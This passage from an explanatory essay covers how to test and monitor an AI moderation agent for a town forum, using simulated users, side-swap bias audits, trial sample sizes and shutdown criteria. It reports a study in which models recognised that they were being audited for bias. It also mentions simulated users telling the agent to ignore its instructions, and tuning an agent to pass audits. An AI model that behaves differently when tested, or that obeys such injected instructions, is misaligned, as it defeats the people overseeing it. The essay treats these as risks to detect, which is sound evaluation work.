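In a simulation, language models play Dana, Omar and the neighbours, and the agent intervenes as it would in the forum. A builder can run thousands of these quarrels, including ones too unpleasant to stage with people. Omar can go silent in one run and tell the agent to ignore its instructions in another. If the agent then takes sides or gets an average wrong, as a facilitator did in the charity discussions, the builder has found a real fault even though the conversation was simulated.

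Success in a simulation proves much less, because simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to try something else instead of pushing back. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The tasks involved flights and shop orders, not quarrels, but a de-escalation agent needs practice with frustrated people even more than a customer-service agent does.

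Test results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users represented speakers of African American and Indian English least accurately. A builder should therefore test the agent with several simulators and with people who write the way the town's residents do.

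A simulated forum can have a realistic average level of toxicity and still misrepresent how quarrels develop. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated forum with data from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Average toxicity was fairly close, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. But the simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as the real ones, while the replies were 0.85 times as toxic. An agent tested there would face too many hostile opening posts and too few hostile replies.

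### What COSMOS can establish

In a real thread, nobody can see what would have happened without a moderation message. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2025) presents COSMOS, a simulator that runs every conversation twice with the same users and topics. In one run, nobody intervenes. In the other, a simulated user who posts something toxic receives a moderation message, which stays in that user's memory and can change what they write later. Other users may then reply more mildly too.

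In the COSMOS simulation, messages tailored to each user, with no prescribed tone, reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of five runs and made no difference in the other. The effect of a generic message ranged from a 6% reduction to a 5% increase. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation works better. But when Bär and colleagues replied to real users on X, tailored replies did worse than scripted ones. A builder who relied on the simulation would have expected the opposite, though the tests aren't directly comparable because the replies on X were public and the messages in COSMOS weren't.

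The simulation could be wrong about this because nobody has compared its users' responses to moderation with those of real people. Fidone and colleagues did check some patterns of toxicity, such as less agreeable users being more toxic, which held both in COSMOS and in Reddit data. But a simulated user may comply with a polite request in its memory simply because developers train language models to follow requests. About 7% of the simulated posts and comments were also not believable as social media content.

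COSMOS is more useful for finding the side effects of a rule. For instance, banning users after their second toxic post removed 45% of all content in its simulation, much of it harmless. But COSMOS can't establish that a message will calm real people. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) similarly describes current simulations as "far from being suited for direct quantitative prediction".

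Even in simulation, it can be hard to choose between two mediators. Li and colleagues scored the messages of six open models, tested the same models on simulated users, and reported that the two tests showed different trends. The paper doesn't make clear whether the simulation figures measure how much hostile language remained or how much it fell. If they measure what remained, the two tests rank the models in almost the same order. If they measure the drop, the order is nearly reversed, and the models with the best-scoring messages calmed users least.

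### Swapping the sides

A builder can check for bias by giving the agent two versions of the same thread with the sides swapped. In one version, someone who opposes closing a street calls a supporter an idiot, and in the other, the supporter uses the same insult against the opponent. The builder then compares what the agent asks of each person, which concessions it suggests and whose arguments it includes in its summary.

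Suppose a builder does this with 50 threads and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| What the agent does | When an opponent of the closure insults someone | When a supporter insults someone |
|---|---|---|
| Asks that person to rephrase | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Suggests that this person concede something | 20 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Includes this person's main argument in the summary | 36 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

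The agent corrects opponents 90% of the time and supporters 60% of the time for the same insult. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the builder can count the threads where the agent corrected only one of the two. Suppose it corrected only the opponent in 18 threads and only the supporter in 3. An unbiased agent would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 times in 10,000, so the builder should fix the agent before going further.

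The builder should test the order of the messages separately. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where models judged legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the conclusion in 11% to 58% of trials. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), which uses debates between models to detect misinformation, tests speaking order and the labels on the two sides separately. For Mill Street, the builder needs four versions of each thread, to cover both message orders and both choices of who insults whom. The builder should run each version several times, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they audited Grok, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

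Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) audited five models for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. When candidates differed only in their names, the models always ranked them equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among other candidates of varying quality. The models also gave ties to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were concealing a bias, but they do make the direct comparison uninformative. A builder should put each version of a thread in a separate session and leave in the usual typos and digressions.

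Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size to find out what their audit could detect. The audit measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a bias of 0.10 from zero. A builder can do the same by telling one copy of the agent to favour the closure strongly and another to favour it slightly. If the audit misses the slight bias, a clean result for the real agent rules out only larger ones.

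Swapping sides tests whether the agent responds the same way to the same behaviour from either side. An agent that passes could still spend most of its time correcting Omar, who has more to lose. Some arguments also can't be swapped, since Dana has no shop rent to pay. For those arguments, the builder can ask supporters and opponents of the closure which points a fair summary must include, then count how many the agent leaves out.

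### What a trial should measure

To show that the agent helps, an operator needs a randomised trial. Some threads get the agent and others don't, and a third group could get a short scripted reminder of the rules. If the reminder works just as well, the agent isn't worth its extra risks. The operator should measure these outcomes separately:

- **Behaviour:** how many insults each person posts over the next month, including in other threads. People who don't know which threads had the agent should do the counting.
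- **Feelings:** how warmly people regard those they argued with, both straight away and a month later.
- **Opinions:** what each person thinks about the closure, in a private survey before and after.
- **Decisions:** what each group chooses.
- **Speaking shares:** how much of the discussion each side writes.

An overall score could hide a serious problem. If insults halved while Omar's share of the words fell from 30% to 10%, the average might still improve. Hale and Gratch also warn that language models used to score feelings may take an overly Western perspective, which could distort the results in other cultures. It is safer to ask participants how they feel and use the model's scores only as a supplement.

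The operator must also count people who leave. Suppose 100 people have the agent. Twenty of them post ten insults a month and the other 80 post one each, so the average is 2.8. The agent doesn't make anyone more polite, but it annoys ten of those 20 so much that they leave. The average among the remaining 90 people is 2.0, so the agent appears to have cut insults by 29%.

Counting the ten as having zero insults would make the result look even better, at 1.8. If Omar quits the forum, the thread may become calmer because the town has lost its main objector. The operator should therefore report departures as a separate outcome, split by side, and still send the surveys to people who leave.

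### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each arm (each group that the trial compares) is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of 0.1 SD, n is about 1,570. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

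A test of neutrality needs a different calculation, because failing to find a shift in opinion doesn't show that there wasn't one. With 200 people in each arm, an estimated shift of 0.1 SD towards the closure would not be statistically significant. But the margin of error would be about 0.2 SD, so the true shift could be anything from 0.1 SD against the closure to 0.3 SD in favour, and an operator couldn't conclude from this that the agent is neutral.

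An equivalence test avoids this mistake. Before the trial, the operator sets the largest shift they would accept, then tests whether the results rule out a larger one in either direction. If the agent truly has no effect on opinions, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² ÷ (largest acceptable shift)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level in each direction, and the 1.28 to 90% power for each of the two tests, so that both succeed about 80% of the time. With a limit of 0.1 SD, n is about 1,710. If the agent shifts opinions by 0.03 SD, showing that the shift is below 0.1 SD takes about 2,520 people per arm.

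| Aim of the trial | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.2 SD | 390 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| Detect an effect of 0.1 SD on any of five outcomes, each tested at the 1% level | 2,340 |
| Show that opinions moved by less than 0.1 SD | 1,710 |
| Show that opinions moved by less than 0.05 SD | 6,850 |

The right limit depends on how close the decision is. In an evenly divided town, a shift of 0.1 SD would move about 4 residents in 100 to the other side, which could easily decide what happens to Mill Street. A limit of 0.05 SD would be safer, but testing it would require 13,700 participants, and few towns have that many people willing to take part. The operator could instead recruit people from many places to discuss similar streets.

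An agent's effect on group decisions is even harder to test, because each group makes only one decision. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of groups that choose closure would take about 385 groups per arm.

### Why conversation partners don't count separately

All the numbers for people assume that each participant's result is independent of the others', but if Dana insults Omar, he is more likely to insult her. Their two results therefore contain less information than results from two strangers in separate threads. When everyone in a conversation is in the same arm, the operator can correct for this by multiplying the number of people by:

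1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each conversation, and ρ (rho) measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). For pairs with a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.3, so detecting 0.1 SD takes about 2,040 people per arm instead of 1,570. For threads of ten people with a ρ of 0.1, it takes about 2,980 people per arm, or roughly 300 threads. Adding more people to the same threads helps little, because at that ρ a thread with 100 participants gives about as much information as nine independent people.

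Parisi and colleagues planned their sample around groups for this reason. Each group also discussed charities with and without a facilitator, so it could serve as its own comparison, which can greatly reduce the number of groups needed. This design works for a series of similar tasks but not for a real quarrel, because Dana and Omar can't repeat their argument without being affected by the first one.

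The agent's effects can also spread from one arm of the trial to the other. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that replies and social contagion make it hard to isolate one user's treatment from another's. If the agent calms Omar on Mill Street and he is then kinder in the bin thread, which has no agent, the difference between the arms shrinks and the agent looks less useful than it is. Assigning whole communities to one arm or the other would reduce this, but the trial would then need many communities.

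### What the Reddit chatbot study could have missed

This arithmetic matters for the null result in *Taming Toxic Talk*. If we treat the 553 people assigned to a chatbot and the 340 controls as a single trial, the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting was:

2.8 × √(1/553 + 1/340) ≈ 0.19 SD

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the researchers analysed the two waves separately. The first wave compared 305 people with only 91 controls, so it could reliably detect effects of about 0.33 SD or larger. The second compared 248 people with 249 controls and could detect effects of about 0.25 SD or larger. Both figures are for all the chatbots in a wave combined, so the tests of individual chatbots could reliably detect only larger effects.

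The paper's estimates for average toxicity are similarly uncertain. In the first wave, toxicity fell by 0.09 standard deviations (SD) relative to the control group (95% confidence interval: a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.15). In the second wave, it rose by 0.05 SD (a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.22). The paper reports these figures in units of two SD, so they are doubled here.

Both results are compatible with a fall of 0.1 SD, the size of the reduction in new xenophobic posts that Hangartner and colleagues found after empathy-based replies. The Reddit experiment is therefore good evidence against a large improvement from a single chat, but it can't rule out a small one. To detect 0.1 SD reliably, the researchers would have needed about 3,140 participants. At the second wave's acceptance rate of 9%, they would have had to send about 34,000 invitations, compared with the 7,393 they sent across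 both waves.

### Monitoring after launch

A trial tests one version of the agent for a limited time, and people may respond differently once the novelty wears off. The operator can keep measuring the agent's effect by leaving it off in a random tenth of threads. If insults later become less common across the forum, comparing those threads with the rest can help show whether the agent caused the decline.

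The logs should record every intervention, what triggered it, and which model and instructions the agent was using. They should also record when the agent evaluated whether to intervene and did not, since bias can show in what it ignores. Logs of private chats need stricter limits. The operator might keep them for 30 days so that a participant can appeal, then delete them if no one has.

Dana and Omar should be able to challenge a correction or a summary, and a person should decide any appeal. If moderators uphold 30% of appeals from shopkeepers but only 10% from other residents, the agent may be too quick to correct shopkeepers. Some people never appeal, so moderators should also review a random sample of interventions.

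Someone other than the operator should also check the agent. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access. A town forum is far too small for these rules to apply, so the council would have to invite an outside auditor itself. The auditor should choose the test threads and keep them secret from the builder, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass.

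The operator should audit the agent again after any change to its model or instructions, even one that looks minor, since a single guideline accounted for most of the lean in Grok's explanations. Before switching models, the operator can run the new version on the same threads as the old one, without letting it post, and compare when each would intervene and what it would write. The operator should also avoid services that update a model without notice, because an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one.

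The operator should decide before launch what would make them switch the agent off, while they have no results to defend. For the Mill Street agent, the conditions could be:

- Switch it off immediately if it reveals something Omar told it in private, invents a fact about a resident, or obeys an instruction hidden in someone's post.
- Return to the previous version if a new one fails the side-swap audit.
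- Pause it if moderators find that more than one in ten of its public corrections were undeserved, or if people on one side start leaving at a higher rate in threads with the agent.
- Retire it if it hasn't reduced insults by a worthwhile amount once the trial has reached its planned size.

A single serious failure justifies immediate action, but the operator should be slower to react to small changes in weekly figures. If they test each week's results at the 5% level, a harmless agent will fail two or three times a year by chance. They could use a stricter threshold or wait for several weeks of data. While the agent is paused, the human moderators take over, so the council needs to keep enough of them to run the forum without it.
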